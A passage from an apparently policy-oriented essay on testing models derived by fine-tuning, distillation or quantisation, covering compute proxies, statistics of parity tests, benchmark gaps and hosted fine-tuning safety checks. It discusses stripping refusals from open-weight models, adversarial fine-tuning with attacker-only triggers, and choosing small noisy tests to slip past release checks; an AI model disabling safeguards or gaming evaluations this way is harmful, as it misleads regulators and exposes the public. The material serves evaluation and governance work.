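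The guidelines' methods give a rough idea of how small this change was. Assuming the chips ran at half their peak speed, the fine-tuning took about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. The original training took about 3.5 × 10²⁴, based on 32.5 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens. The modification therefore used about 1/280,000 of the original compute. The researchers could have repeated it about 90,000 times before reaching the one-third limit.

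Lowering the limit would not solve the problem, because compute did not predict the gain even within this project. The choice of examples mattered more than a large increase in compute. Training on the full pool of 59,000 examples took 394 chip-hours, about 56 times as many as training on the selected examples, and the resulting model answered only one more competition question correctly. A model trained on 1,000 examples picked at random from the pool answered four fewer than the model trained on the selected ones.

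The source of the examples can matter just as much. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek, 2025) compares two ways of improving the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model. More than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning brought it to 47.0% on the same competition, while fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples produced with DeepSeek's much larger R1 model brought it to 72.6%. Even if each example was 10,000 tokens long and the model trained on them three times, the fine-tuning would have used a little over a thousandth of the compute used to train the base model.

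Compute can mislead in the other direction too. OpenAI made a serious attempt to train gpt-oss to hack better, and its scores barely moved.

There are two reasonable objections to this evidence. Most of the gains were in maths, which is not itself a dangerous capability. The fine-tuning may also have mostly drawn out abilities that the base model already had, which the original developer might have found through careful elicitation. But the developer would have had to look for them, and Meta, for one, left malicious fine-tuning out of its tests of an open-weight coding model. Qwen2.5-32B was also trained with well below 10²⁵ operations, so a model like it would normally not need a systemic-risk assessment at all.

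Distillation is the harder case for the foreseeability argument. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, four months before DeepSeek released R1, so it could not have tested what Qwen2.5 would learn with R1 as its teacher.

### Checking a proxy against measured change

Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest finding out by experiment which proxies work. Besides compute, they consider the cost of a modification, the amount and variety of its data, and its "strength", for instance how many parameters changed and by how much. Any of these could be absolute or relative to the original model. They propose the following procedure for each method of modification:

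1. Choose the measures that describe the modification.
2. Design experiments that vary them systematically.
3. Run the experiments on several models.
4. Measure how far each model's capability profile moved.
5. If one measure or a combination predicts the movement well enough, set a limit on it that corresponds to the largest acceptable change in the profile.

To test quantisation, a regulator might store several models at 8, 6 and 4 bits per weight and compare each version's capabilities with the original's. If the number of bits reliably predicted the change in capability, later modifiers could report the number of bits and skip the capability tests.

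Pacchiardi and colleagues have not run these experiments. They think a regulator could start with the few methods behind most derived models, such as low-cost fine-tuning, distillation and quantisation. The plan seems most promising for quantisation, which applies the same operation to every model and uses no new training data. It looks much less promising for fine-tuning, since the results from *s1* suggest that the content of the data can matter more than the amount.

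A proxy could also predict the typical change well but miss the cases that matter. Suppose 99 out of 100 small fine-tunes barely change a model and one makes it much better at hacking. A limit based on the average would look very accurate while missing the only dangerous model. The experiments would therefore need to include people trying to get the largest dangerous gain from a given amount of compute, and to measure gains in dangerous domains separately.

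### Compute as one signal among several

Williams and colleagues compare three policies: regulating downstream modifiers directly, requiring original developers to guard against risky modifications, and relying on voluntary guidance and existing liability law. They favour guidance for now and, when governments do regulate, duties on original developers. They would regulate modifiers directly only if these measures proved insufficient. Under the duties on original developers, the developer of a hosted model might have to block fine-tuning that uses more than 10% of the original compute, or run extra checks before allowing it, but this wouldn't work for open weights.

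If regulators do cover modifiers directly, Williams and colleagues want criteria that track risk, are easy to measure, are hard to game and don't apply to too many people. None of the obvious candidates meets all four conditions.

| What the rule looks at | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used | Easy to measure | Misses cheap but risky changes |
| Amount of data | May track risk better than the type of modification does | Misses small datasets with large effects |
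| Type of data | Can target subjects such as biological weapons | Hard to separate from ordinary biology |
| Capability gain | Likely to track some risks well | Requires testing after the modification |

They therefore sketch a rule that combines several signals. It would apply only if the original model was already regulated, and only to modifiers who had knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards or had other reason to believe that the risk might now be unacceptable. Such reasons could include a warning from the original developer, much better performance on tasks from high-risk domains, or heavy use of compute. These modifiers would have to register with the regulator and show either that the risk was still acceptable or that they had taken effective steps to reduce it.

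Williams and colleagues discuss a useful comparison with aviation, where regulators treat a change to an aircraft as minor if it has no appreciable effect on properties such as weight, balance, structural strength and reliability. Counting the hours mechanics spent on the change would be a poor substitute for assessing these effects.

Compute could still be a first filter, with a capability test for the models it selects. The difficulty is that the second test never sees a model that the filter lets through. If the filter selects a share *f* of the dangerous models and the capability test catches a share *t* of those, the whole procedure catches

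*f* × *t*.

If only one in ten dangerous modifications used enough compute to be selected for testing, a test that caught 90% of those selected would find only 9% of all dangerous modifications. A compute filter should therefore send very large modifications straight to testing, but it should not clear a modification just because it is small.

For small modifications, three questions would make a better filter than compute: whether the base model or any teacher model is capable enough to be worrying, whether the training data covered a dangerous domain, and whether the modifier weakened the safeguards. A developer could answer these about as quickly as it could estimate compute, though somebody would still have to check the answers of small modifiers. If the base model was capable enough to worry about, the cyber specialist would need a category test because of its training data. The customer-service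 version would not need one, and neither would the maths tutor unless it had learned from a stronger teacher. The model without safeguards would need a different kind of review.

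## How often chance error changes the verdict

A benchmark comparison may give different answers when repeated, even if the model hasn't changed, whereas a compute proxy gives the same answer every time. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, on six benchmarks with 25,282 questions in all. They then ran it four more times, once with the same command and once each with different serving software, fewer chips and an older type of chip. Compared with the first run, between 1.3% and 2.8% of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The cause is rounding error, which can change one word of an answer and so everything that follows it.

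Each of the four repeat runs scored higher than the first on at least one benchmark. A test with no margin would therefore have failed the unchanged model all four times. The largest rise was about half a point, so even a modest margin would have prevented these failures.

Scores vary more from run to run when agents work through many steps. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) had coding agents attempt the same 500 software problems ten times under each of twelve set-ups. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the set-up.

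### Ten benchmarks and no real change

Suppose a derived model is exactly as capable as its reference model, so that any measured difference is due to chance. Leaving ties aside, it has an even chance of scoring higher on any one benchmark. If a strict test has ten benchmarks with independent errors and no margin, the model passes with probability

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024.

A margin makes the unchanged model much less likely to fail by chance. The *standard error* of a difference is the typical size of the chance error in it. With a margin of two standard errors, the unchanged model passes any one benchmark 97.7% of the time and all ten 79% of the time.

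Testers might instead check each benchmark for a rise significant at the 5% level, meaning that chance alone would produce such a large rise only 5% of the time. With ten benchmarks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of benchmarks. Each benchmark then needs a rise that chance would produce only 0.5% of the time, and the overall false-alarm rate falls to just under 5%.

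These figures change if the errors are correlated, for example because benchmarks share questions or a quirk of the test software shifts several scores together. The table shows how often an unchanged model passes all ten benchmarks.

| Rule on each benchmark | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0.1% | 9% | 50% |
| Margin of two standard errors | 79% | 87% | 98% |
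| No significant rise at the 5% level | 60% | 75% | 95% |
| No significant rise at the 0.5% level | 95% | 96% | 99.5% |

Correlation makes false alarms rarer within one test, but it can also link the verdicts on different models. If a platform compares every derived model with one stored run of the reference model, and that run's score was unrepresentative by chance, unchanged models will keep failing until someone runs the reference again.

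A category test with two benchmarks has fewer chances to go wrong. At the 5% level, its false-alarm rate is about 10%.

### The standard error of a difference

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), written at Anthropic, is the main source for this kind of calculation. Miller treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of questions that would test the same skill. If a model would get a share *p* of the pool right, the standard error of its score on *n* questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At 70% accuracy on 500 questions, the standard error is about 2 percentage points.

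A parity test compares two such scores, each with its own error. If the errors are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard errors) add up, so the standard error of the difference is

√(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.42/500) ≈ 2.9 points.

In that case, two standard errors are almost 6 points, and many benchmarks for dangerous skills are smaller than this one. Meta's coding model solved 10 of 40 hacking challenges and the weakest reference model solved 7, a difference of 7.5 points. If each model had one attempt and the results are treated as independent, the standard error of that difference is about 9 points, so the comparison provides very little evidence about which model is better at hacking.

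Even these standard errors may be too small. Some benchmarks ask several questions about the same passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. On one such reading benchmark, Miller found that allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error. Testers would need about nine times as much data to make up for that.

### Pairing the answers

Treating the two scores as independent wastes information when both models have answered the same questions. A derived model usually gets most of the same questions right as its base, and those questions reveal nothing about which model is better. Only the flips matter. If a share *f* of the answers flip and there is no real change, the standard error of the difference is

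√(*f*/*n*).

If 10% of answers to a 500-question benchmark change between correct and incorrect from one version to the other, the standard error of the paired difference in scores is 1.4 percentage points, half the unpaired figure. An unpaired comparison would need four times as many questions to be as precise.

Kübler and colleagues turn this into an exact test for losses, which also works for gains with the roles reversed. If 50 answers flip and ability is unchanged, each flip is equally likely to be a gain or a loss. For the derived model's improvement to be significant at the 5% level, at least 32 of the 50 flips would have to be gains. With 32 gains and 18 losses, its score would rise by 2.8 points. Without pairing, the rise would have to be about 4.8 points.

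How much pairing helps depends on how closely the models are related. In Kübler and colleagues' tests, between 4% and 13% of answers flipped for compressed versions of the 8B model, and 21% flipped for a pruned and distilled version of a sister model. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared over 100,000 pairs of models and found that pairing roughly halves the variance for a typical pair. Pairing requires the reference model's individual answers, but a small developer may have only a published score, and the reference model may no longer be available to run.

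Testers can reduce the noise further by having each model answer every question several times and averaging the results. This reduces the randomness in the answers but not the luck of which questions are on the test. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark of 164 questions, Wang estimates that an unpaired comparison of typical models needs a difference of 11 points to be significant. Pairing cuts this to 8 points, and adding averaging cuts it to between 2 and 4.

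Averaging over repeated runs is expensive when testing agents. If the score of a single run has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, testers need about nine runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference at the usual two-sided 5% significance level, and about 36 runs of each for a 1-point difference. These numbers account only for variation between runs on the same problems.

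Miller advises against reducing chance error by lowering the model's temperature, the setting for how random its choice of words is, because this changes the behaviour being measured. Bjarnason and colleagues' results show such a change for Qwen3-32B and DeepSWE-Preview, a version of it fine-tuned for coding. With one set of agent software and the developers' recommended temperatures, Qwen3-32B solved 23.9% of the problems and DeepSWE-Preview solved 34.4%. At temperature zero, they solved 22.3% and 19.2%. A parity test at temperature zero would therefore have passed DeepSWE-Preview, even though it was more than 10 points better in normal use. The runs at temperature zero were also no more consistent.

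### What an average gains and hides

Averaging scores over *T* benchmarks divides the standard error by √*T* if the errors are independent and equal in size. With six benchmarks and a standard error of 2.9 points on each, the standard error of the average is 1.2 points. A real gain of 2 points on every benchmark is therefore easier to detect in the average than in any single score.

A gain on only one benchmark is harder to detect, because averaging over *T* benchmarks divides the gain by *T* but the noise by only √*T*. A 12-point gain that is about four standard errors on its own benchmark is 1.7 standard errors in the average of six, and well under one in an average of 41.

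The verdicts on models A to D in earlier sections used a 2-point margin and treated the scores as exact. The next table adds chance error to the scores, assuming that each of the six benchmarks has 500 questions and the standard errors just calculated.

| Test with a 2-point margin | Unchanged model passes, unpaired | Unchanged model passes, paired | Model B (cyber specialist) passes, unpaired |
|---|---|---|---|
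| Strict, six benchmarks | 19% | 61% | Under 0.1% |
| Category, two benchmarks | 57% | 85% | Under 0.1% |
| Average of six | 95% | Over 99.9% | 98% |

The strict test almost never passes B, but without pairing it also fails four out of five unchanged models. The test based on the average rarely fails an unchanged model, but it passes B nearly every time. With more data, the strict test would fail far fewer unchanged models, but the test based on the average would be even more likely to pass B.

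Kübler and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of models that had become worse. Pooling all the questions worked best when scores had fallen slightly on every benchmark, and using the largest standardised drop worked best when they had fallen on only one. Fisher's method, which combines the p-values from the separate benchmarks, was a good compromise.

Their real data include a possible case of dilution. The 8B model with its weights stored at 8 bits was only 0.11 points worse overall, which is well within chance. But on a graduate-level science benchmark it lost 17 answers and gained 4, and the largest-drop test was significant. Because they tested 17 variants, one such result could still be luck.

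### Two burdens of proof

The calculations so far mostly cover false alarms. Missed gains are usually worse in a release test, and how often they happen depends on who has the burden of proof and what they must show.

If the measured gain is *ĝ*, its standard error is *s* and the margin is *ε*, a rule can pass the model under any of three conditions:

- **The measured gain is small:** *ĝ* ≤ *ε*.
- **No gain above the margin was detected:** *ĝ* − 1.645*s* ≤ *ε*.
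- **A gain above the margin was ruled out:** *ĝ* + 1.645*s* ≤ *ε*.

The number 1.645 corresponds to one-sided 95% confidence. Under the second rule, the model fails only if there is good evidence that it has improved too much. Under the third, known in medicine as a non-inferiority test, the model needs good evidence that it has not improved too much in order to pass.

The table shows the three rules applied to an unchanged model and to model B on the cyber exercises alone, where the base model scores 30% and B's true score is 42%. The margin is 2 points and the answers are unpaired. The figures for 40 exercises are rough.

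| Rule | 40 exercises: unchanged / B | 400 exercises: unchanged / B | 6,500 exercises: unchanged / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured gain is small | 58% / 17% | 73% / 0.1% | 99% / under 0.1% |
| No gain detected | 97% / 76% | 99% / 9% | Over 99.9% / under 0.1% |
| Gain ruled out | 7% / 0.5% | 15% / under 0.1% | 80% / under 0.1% |

With 40 exercises, B passes the "no gain detected" rule three times out of four, despite a real improvement of 12 points. A developer who wants to pass therefore has an incentive to use a short, noisy test instead of a good one. Requiring developers to rule out a gain reverses this incentive, because almost every model would fail a short test.

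Corrections for multiple tests make the "no gain detected" rule even weaker. If the cyber benchmark is one of ten and the testers apply a Bonferroni correction, B's chance of passing it rises from 76% to 95% with 40 exercises, and from 9% to 35% with 400.

*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) demonstrates this in a simulation, though its concern is losses rather than gains. The updated model was better in 31 categories but 2.2 points worse in the last, where the limit was 2. With 512 observations per category, a rule that released the model unless it detected harm released it in 99.7% of trials. A rule that required proof of no excessive loss released it in 2.6%. The example somewhat favors the stricter rule, since hardly any test could detect that a loss was 0.2 points over the limit, and the lenient rule would do better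 against a large violation. But the stricter rule kept wrong releases below its 5% target even with a violation this small.

They also point out that the stricter rule needs no Bonferroni correction when every category must pass. An unsafe model can get through only by passing in a category where it is unsafe, and the chance of that is at most 5%, however many other categories there are. But safe models are more likely to be rejected, because each added category gives them another chance to fail. When Zhang and colleagues tried the procedure on a public dataset of handwritten digits, it rejected every update because there was too little data to prove anything.

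### How many questions are enough

A non-inferiority test therefore needs a sample large enough to give harmless models a fair chance. Adapting Miller's formula to a one-sided test with a margin, the number of questions is

*n* = (*z*_α + *z*_β)² × *V* / (*ε* − *γ*)².

Here *z*_α is 1.645 for 95% confidence, *z*_β is 0.842 for 80% power (an 80% chance that the model passes), *γ* is the model's true gain, and *V* is the variance of the difference on a single question. At 70% accuracy, *V* is 0.42 for unpaired answers. For paired answers with little or no true gain, *V* is about equal to the share of answers that flip between right and wrong.

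To rule out a 2-point gain for a model that has not changed, the two calculations are

- **Unpaired:** 6.18 × 0.42 / 0.02² ≈ 6,500 questions.
- **Paired, with 10% of answers flipping:** 6.18 × 0.10 / 0.02² ≈ 1,550 questions.

Because the margin is squared, halving it quadruples the number of questions.

| Margin | Questions, unpaired | Questions, paired with 10% flips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 26,000 | 6,200 |
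| 2 points | 6,500 | 1,550 |
| 3 points | 2,900 | 690 |
| 5 points | 1,040 | 250 |

A small real gain also makes the test much harder to pass. If the model has truly gained half a point, the paired test with a 2-point margin needs about 2,750 questions. If it has gained the full 2 points, its chance of passing is by design no more than 5%, however much data is collected.

These figures are for one benchmark. With ten independent benchmarks, each with 80% power, an unchanged model passes all of them only 11% of the time. Raising that to 80% requires about 3,350 paired questions per benchmark. This is a strong practical argument for a category test, or for pooling related benchmarks into one score per domain.

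Few tests of dangerous skills are close to this size. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) notes that newer specialised benchmarks often have only tens to hundreds of questions per task, because experts have to write the questions. One legal benchmark of 510 labelled contracts cost an estimated $2 million. The paper also shows that the usual error bars are too narrow on small tests, including in paired comparisons. With 100 questions, a nominal 95% interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time.

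The usual formula for standard error breaks down at extreme scores. If two models both fail all 40 exercises, it gives a standard error of zero, as if the testers had proved that neither has any ability. But a model that would solve 7% of such exercises still has about a 5% chance of failing all 40. Bowyer and colleagues recommend other methods, including Bayesian intervals, that handle small samples better and take only a few lines of code.

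Testers can save some effort by choosing questions carefully. Kübler and colleagues almost halved a 12,032-question benchmark and kept most of the flips by dropping questions that the base model always got right or always got wrong over ten slightly randomised runs. This is sensible for finding damage from compression, but it could be a serious mistake in a parity test, because a new ability would show up on the questions that the base model always got wrong.

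Testers can also save effort by stopping as soon as the result is clear, but an ordinary significance test is not valid if they keep checking it and stop when they like the answer. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) gives a method that keeps the error rate below a chosen limit no matter when testers stop. The method classifies an update as improved, worsened or negligibly changed, and uses an AI judge to pick which answers people should check.

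### Setting the margin

The non-inferiority rule can also combine the EU Code's "negligible margin of error" and its safety margin as separate terms in one inequality. The negligible margin is the tolerance *ε*, the largest true gain that would not matter. The safety margin is the allowance for noise, 1.645*s*, which the developer adds to the measured gain before comparing the total with *ε*.

On this reading, with a tolerance of 2 points and 500 paired questions of which 10% flip, the allowance for noise is 2.3 points. To pass, the derived model would have to score at least 0.3 points below the reference model, which an unchanged model would do about 41% of the time. With unpaired answers, it would have to score at least 2.8 points below the reference. A developer can improve an unchanged model's odds of passing by using more questions.

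Samwald and colleagues require evaluations to be rigorous and reproducible but give no confidence level or sample size. A developer could therefore also read "margin of error" as permission for any rise within two standard errors. At 70% accuracy and without pairing, that would allow a measured rise of almost 6 points on 500 questions and 13 points on 100. This reading would allow larger gains on less precise tests, which would be hard to reconcile with the requirement for a safety margin.

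Drug regulators are more precise about the confidence they expect. Under European Medicines Agency guidance, a company claiming that a new drug is not materially worse than an old one must show that the whole 95% confidence interval is on the right side of the margin, which is equivalent to 97.5% confidence in one direction. In the 2-point example, this standard would raise the requirement to about 8,200 unpaired questions or 1,960 paired ones. The agency sets no universal margin and wants companies to justify theirs on both clinical and statistical grounds.

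The tolerance should also depend on the risk, and testers should set it before they see the results. Suppose experts think serious concern begins at a score of 55 on a biology test. A tolerance of 2 points is then reasonable for a reference model that scores 40 but much too generous for one that scores 54. A regulator might also want more than 95% confidence before anyone publishes weights, which can't be withdrawn afterward, and less when a wrong pass only lets the developer skip an outside evaluation.

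The choice of margin can decide the verdict on its own. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, found statistically significant differences of up to 4.8 points between the two languages for four models, but still classed the languages as equivalent because its margin was 10 points. That margin may be fine for comparing translations of a puzzle, but a difference of 4.8 points could matter a great deal on a test of laboratory skills.

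Developers can make such choices easier to check by publishing the largest gain that their data cannot rule out. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what models can report about their own computation, reports the tightest margin its data support instead of choosing one in advance. If a derived model showed no measured gain on 500 paired questions, a tenth of which flipped, the largest gain not ruled out would be 2.3 points. A regulator who tolerates a gain of 3 points could accept that result, and one who tolerates only 2 could ask for a test with more questions.

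## What capability scores leave out

More questions make a comparison more precise, but they don't help if they test the wrong thing. A platform that compares two models on 100,000 history and law questions will learn very accurately whether the derived model knows more about those subjects, but almost nothing about whether it has become better at hacking. More questions also don't correct the errors that can arise when testers draw out one model's abilities better than the other's, or when a modification changes how the model behaves but not what it can do.

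### How many questions concern dangerous abilities?

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked how well popular benchmarks match the EU Code's lists of risky capabilities and propensities. They read public reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks these companies use. They then chose five established benchmarks and a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert-written questions. The six contain 194,955 questions, more than half of them from MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions in 57 subjects.

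Gemini 2.5 Flash, an AI model, labelled each question with the capabilities and propensities it tests. Experts had already labelled a sample of 597 questions, and Gemini agreed with them more closely than two other models did. Its agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

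| What the questions test | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to make things up | About 105,000 |
| Discriminatory bias | About 56,000 |
| Unreliable performance | About 36,000 |
| Manipulation and deception | 642 |
| Offensive hacking | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
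| Automated AI research | 0 |

Prandi and colleagues also averaged the percentages for the six benchmarks, so that MMLU's size would not dominate the result. By this average, 61.6% of the relevant questions tested the tendency to make things up and 31.2% tested unreliable performance. One question can count under several headings.

If a derived model went from 10 right answers on the 31 hacking questions to all 31, its score on the whole collection would rise by about 0.01 points, which is too little for anyone to notice.

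Even the large numbers are less reassuring than they look. Most of the questions counted as testing whether a model makes things up are ordinary MMLU questions, included because a wrong answer to a factual question is a false statement. Prandi and colleagues also estimate that 88% of the collection bears on harmful manipulation, but they count bias and made-up facts as components of manipulation.

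The study left out coding and maths benchmarks, which probably explains part of the zero for automated AI research. It also left out the specialised tests that companies run for dangerous skills, such as OpenAI's biology tests and Meta's hacking challenges. The study is good evidence that a developer can't test for these things with the benchmarks everyone already runs, which are the ones a small company would naturally use. Because of the omissions, it doesn't show that nobody can test for them.

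A broad set of benchmarks may detect a danger that nobody predicted, but only if at least one question depends on the dangerous ability. This limitation weakens one argument for the strict test.

### New ability or better use of an old one?

A fine-tuned model may score higher because it has learned something new, or because it makes better use of an ability the base model already had. If each model gets only one try at each question, the two cases can look identical.

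Model B, the cyber specialist, scored 42 on the cyber exercises, while its base scored 30. The table gives two invented explanations for the rise.

| | Base | B, if only more reliable | B, if it has new skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises the model can ever solve | 60% | 60% | 84% |
| Chance of solving one of these on each try | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Score with one try | 30% | 42% | 42% |
| Score with ten tries | 59.9% | 60.0% | 83.9% |

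When each model gets ten tries at each exercise, the 12-point gap disappears if B is only more reliable and doubles if B has new skills. Real results would be less clear, because some exercises are much harder than others. The method also fails where guessing is easy. A model that guesses at random on a four-option question has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten tries.

Testers shouldn't ignore a gain in reliability. Someone attacking a piece of software can often run the model again until the attack works, so the base model with enough tries may serve them nearly as well as B. But in laboratory work, each mistake may waste weeks. Suppose a task has five steps and each must work the first time. A model that succeeds at each step 50% of the time completes the task about 3% of the time, while one that succeeds at each step 70% of the time completes it about 17% of the time.

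### Equal effort for both models

If testers put more effort into one model than the other, the difference in scores partly reflects their own work.

Something like this may have happened in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, where Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small chat models on several tasks, mainly to study safety. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.2-1B scored 19.3% on school science questions, most of which had four options, so guessing would have scored about 25%. It scored 42.1% on yes-or-no questions about a passage, where guessing would have scored about 50%. After fine-tuning on each task, it scored 68.6% and 87.3%, respectively.

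A model that scores below chance is probably not answering in the format the marking program expects, so part of the gain may come from learning to reply with a single letter or word. The results for another set of science questions also look odd. Before fine-tuning, Qwen-3-8B scored 23.7%, below the smaller Qwen-3-4B at 29.5%, and afterwards it scored 77.7%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues acknowledge that differences in answer format may have led them to underestimate some models.

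If a test underestimates the base model's capabilities, it shows a false gain, so a harmless derived model may fail. Underestimating the derived model is worse because it can hide a real gain.

Testers should give each model the same budget of time, attempts and computation, find the set-up that suits it best, and compare the best results. The prompts can differ, because a fine-tuned model may work best with the kind of prompt it saw in training, which may not suit the base model. If answer format is a problem, testers can briefly train both models on the format. If the weights will be public, the budget should also cover worst-case fine-tuning like OpenAI's with gpt-oss.

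If this work shows that B's gain was ability the base model already had, B's developer might argue that B adds nothing new and should pass. That finding would also cast doubt on the base model's assessment. The EU Code expects evaluators to try as hard as a relevant attacker would, and they probably didn't if a cheap fine-tune brings out another 12 points of hacking ability. Evaluators would then need to reassess the base model before anyone uses it as a safe reference.

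### Thousands of models like D

Model D passes the strict, aggregate and category tests because its makers removed its refusals and left its abilities almost unchanged. Such a change is realistic, as OpenAI's refusal-free version of gpt-oss showed.

Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They don't expect a complete technical fix, because enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and protective methods can only make this take more work.

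Some people who want such a model mean no harm. OpenAI needed one to find out what an attacker could do with gpt-oss, and outside safety researchers have similar reasons. But a model's capability score is the same whether researchers keep its weights in a locked laboratory or post them on a public website.

### What harmless fine-tuning does to safeguards

Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) analyses the trade-off between safety and capability mathematically and finds that it improves when the data used to preserve safety overlap with the data for the new task. The risk may therefore be greater for a developer whose task is very different from the original safety training.

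To measure the effect, Vishnubhotla and colleagues put 1,840 harmful requests to each of their four models before and after fine-tuning on harmless data. The table shows the percentage of responses that another AI model, Meta's Llama Guard 3, classified as harmful. The "after" figures are for the fine-tuned version of each model that was most accurate at its new task.

| Model | Before | After maths | After science with reasoning | After science with one-letter answers | After yes-or-no reading questions |
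|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

The rate rose in 11 of the 16 cases and fell in five, though some changes are small enough to be due to chance. The most alarming figures, 48.7% and 35.8%, are probably misleading. After training on one-letter answers, the Qwen models tended to answer harmful requests with a single letter too. These replies were useless, but Llama Guard classed many as unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore recommend always checking whether replies are coherent before trusting a safety score.

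The results also depended on which harmful requests were used and which judge scored the replies. After training on maths, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another. When the researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B to follow general instructions, Llama Guard flagged fewer replies as harmful as training went on, while a second judge, which scored only whether the model complied, recorded more compliance overall. The two judges were measuring different things, since a model can comply with a dubious request and still give a safe answer.

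Harmful replies generally became more common during the first two passes through the training data and then less common, so a developer who stopped early to save money could end up with a less safe model than one who kept training.

The tests used small models and a low-compute form of fine-tuning, and were all in English, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger models. Still, a developer can't assume that safeguards will or won't survive harmless training. Model C, the maths tutor, therefore needs a safety check even though it passes the category test.

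Developers have some ways to limit the damage. The researchers tried SafeLoRA, which adjusts the weight changes after training to preserve safe behaviour. Ordinary fine-tuning on maths gave Llama-3.1-8B an accuracy of 68.5% and a harmful-reply rate of 6.9%. The most accurate SafeLoRA version was almost as accurate, at 67.8%, and had a harmful-reply rate of 3.2%. But for Qwen-3-8B trained on science with reasoning, SafeLoRA lowered accuracy and made harmful replies more common.

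### Does the EU Code already cover this?

The EU Code's condition on known differences covers propensities and safeguards, so it rules out model D if the developer is honest. It works less well for accidental losses, because a company that has never tested its fine-tuned model's refusals may sincerely believe they are intact. The Code refers to differences that a company could reasonably expect to raise the risk, and research on accidental losses is public. A careful company should therefore measure its model's refusals before it says it knows of no relevant difference. The Code would be better if it stated this explicitly.

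### Safety checks on hosted fine-tuning services

Some companies that let customers fine-tune their models run such a test. The customer uploads training data, and the company trains the model on its own servers and checks the result before the customer can use it.

According to OpenAI's customer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company tests each finished model in 13 categories. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written for GPT-4o and GPT-4, describes a similar check in four categories.

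| | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| What the company checks | The finished model | The training data, then the finished model |
| Categories | Advice that breaks OpenAI's policies; threatening harassment; hate; threatening hate; sensitive data; highly sensitive data; illicit acts; propaganda; self-harm instructions; self-harm intent; sexual content; sexual content involving minors; violence | Violence; sexual content; hate and fairness; self-harm |
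| Limit | Preset for each category | Preset, and customers cannot change it |
| If the model fails | OpenAI blocks deployment and names the categories | Microsoft blocks deployment, names the categories and does not charge for the training |

Neither company gives figures for its limits. Microsoft defines a "defect rate" for its safety evaluations as the share of test cases that exceed a chosen level of severity. If *f* of *N* responses in a category are harmful and the limit is *t*, the model passes when

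*f*/*N* ≤ *t*.

A fixed limit on harmful replies is not a parity test, because it doesn't compare the model with its base. Qwen-3-4B gave harmful replies to 27% of requests before any fine-tuning. A parity test against that model would pass a derived model that gave harmful replies to 25%, whereas a fixed limit of 10% would not. But the same limit would pass a derived model with a rate of 8% even if its base had a rate of 0.5%, a sixteenfold increase. It is therefore sensible to require both tests, since each catches failures that the other misses.

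Failing also has a harsher consequence than under the EU Code, because the model can't run on that service. But the customer can revise the data and try again.

Most of the categories in these checks concern everyday harms, and none is specifically about biological weapons or cyberattack, though OpenAI's category for illicit acts may cover some such requests. OpenAI also tells customers to run their own evaluations. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that an attacker's training data may look innocent, and that the finished model may seem harmless until it receives a trigger only the attacker knows. The checks are probably much better at catching accidents than at catching a determined attacker.

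The test can also change. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reports that a model retrained with the same data and settings failed a check that the earlier model had passed. A reply says that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again. A company that relies on such a check should keep a fixed version of it to tell whether the model or the test has changed.

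OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations new to fine-tuning lost access on 7 May 2026, and active customers will not be able to start new training after 6 January 2027. Their existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires the base models. The closure removes one source of new modified models, but people can still modify models with open weights. Stanford HAI, a university research institute, argued in a policy brief that letting customers fine-tune a closed model brings its risk much closer to that of an open one. That is a good reason to check fine-tuned closed models, although the company hosting one can still withdraw it if it proves dangerous.

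### Comparing answers with CAPA

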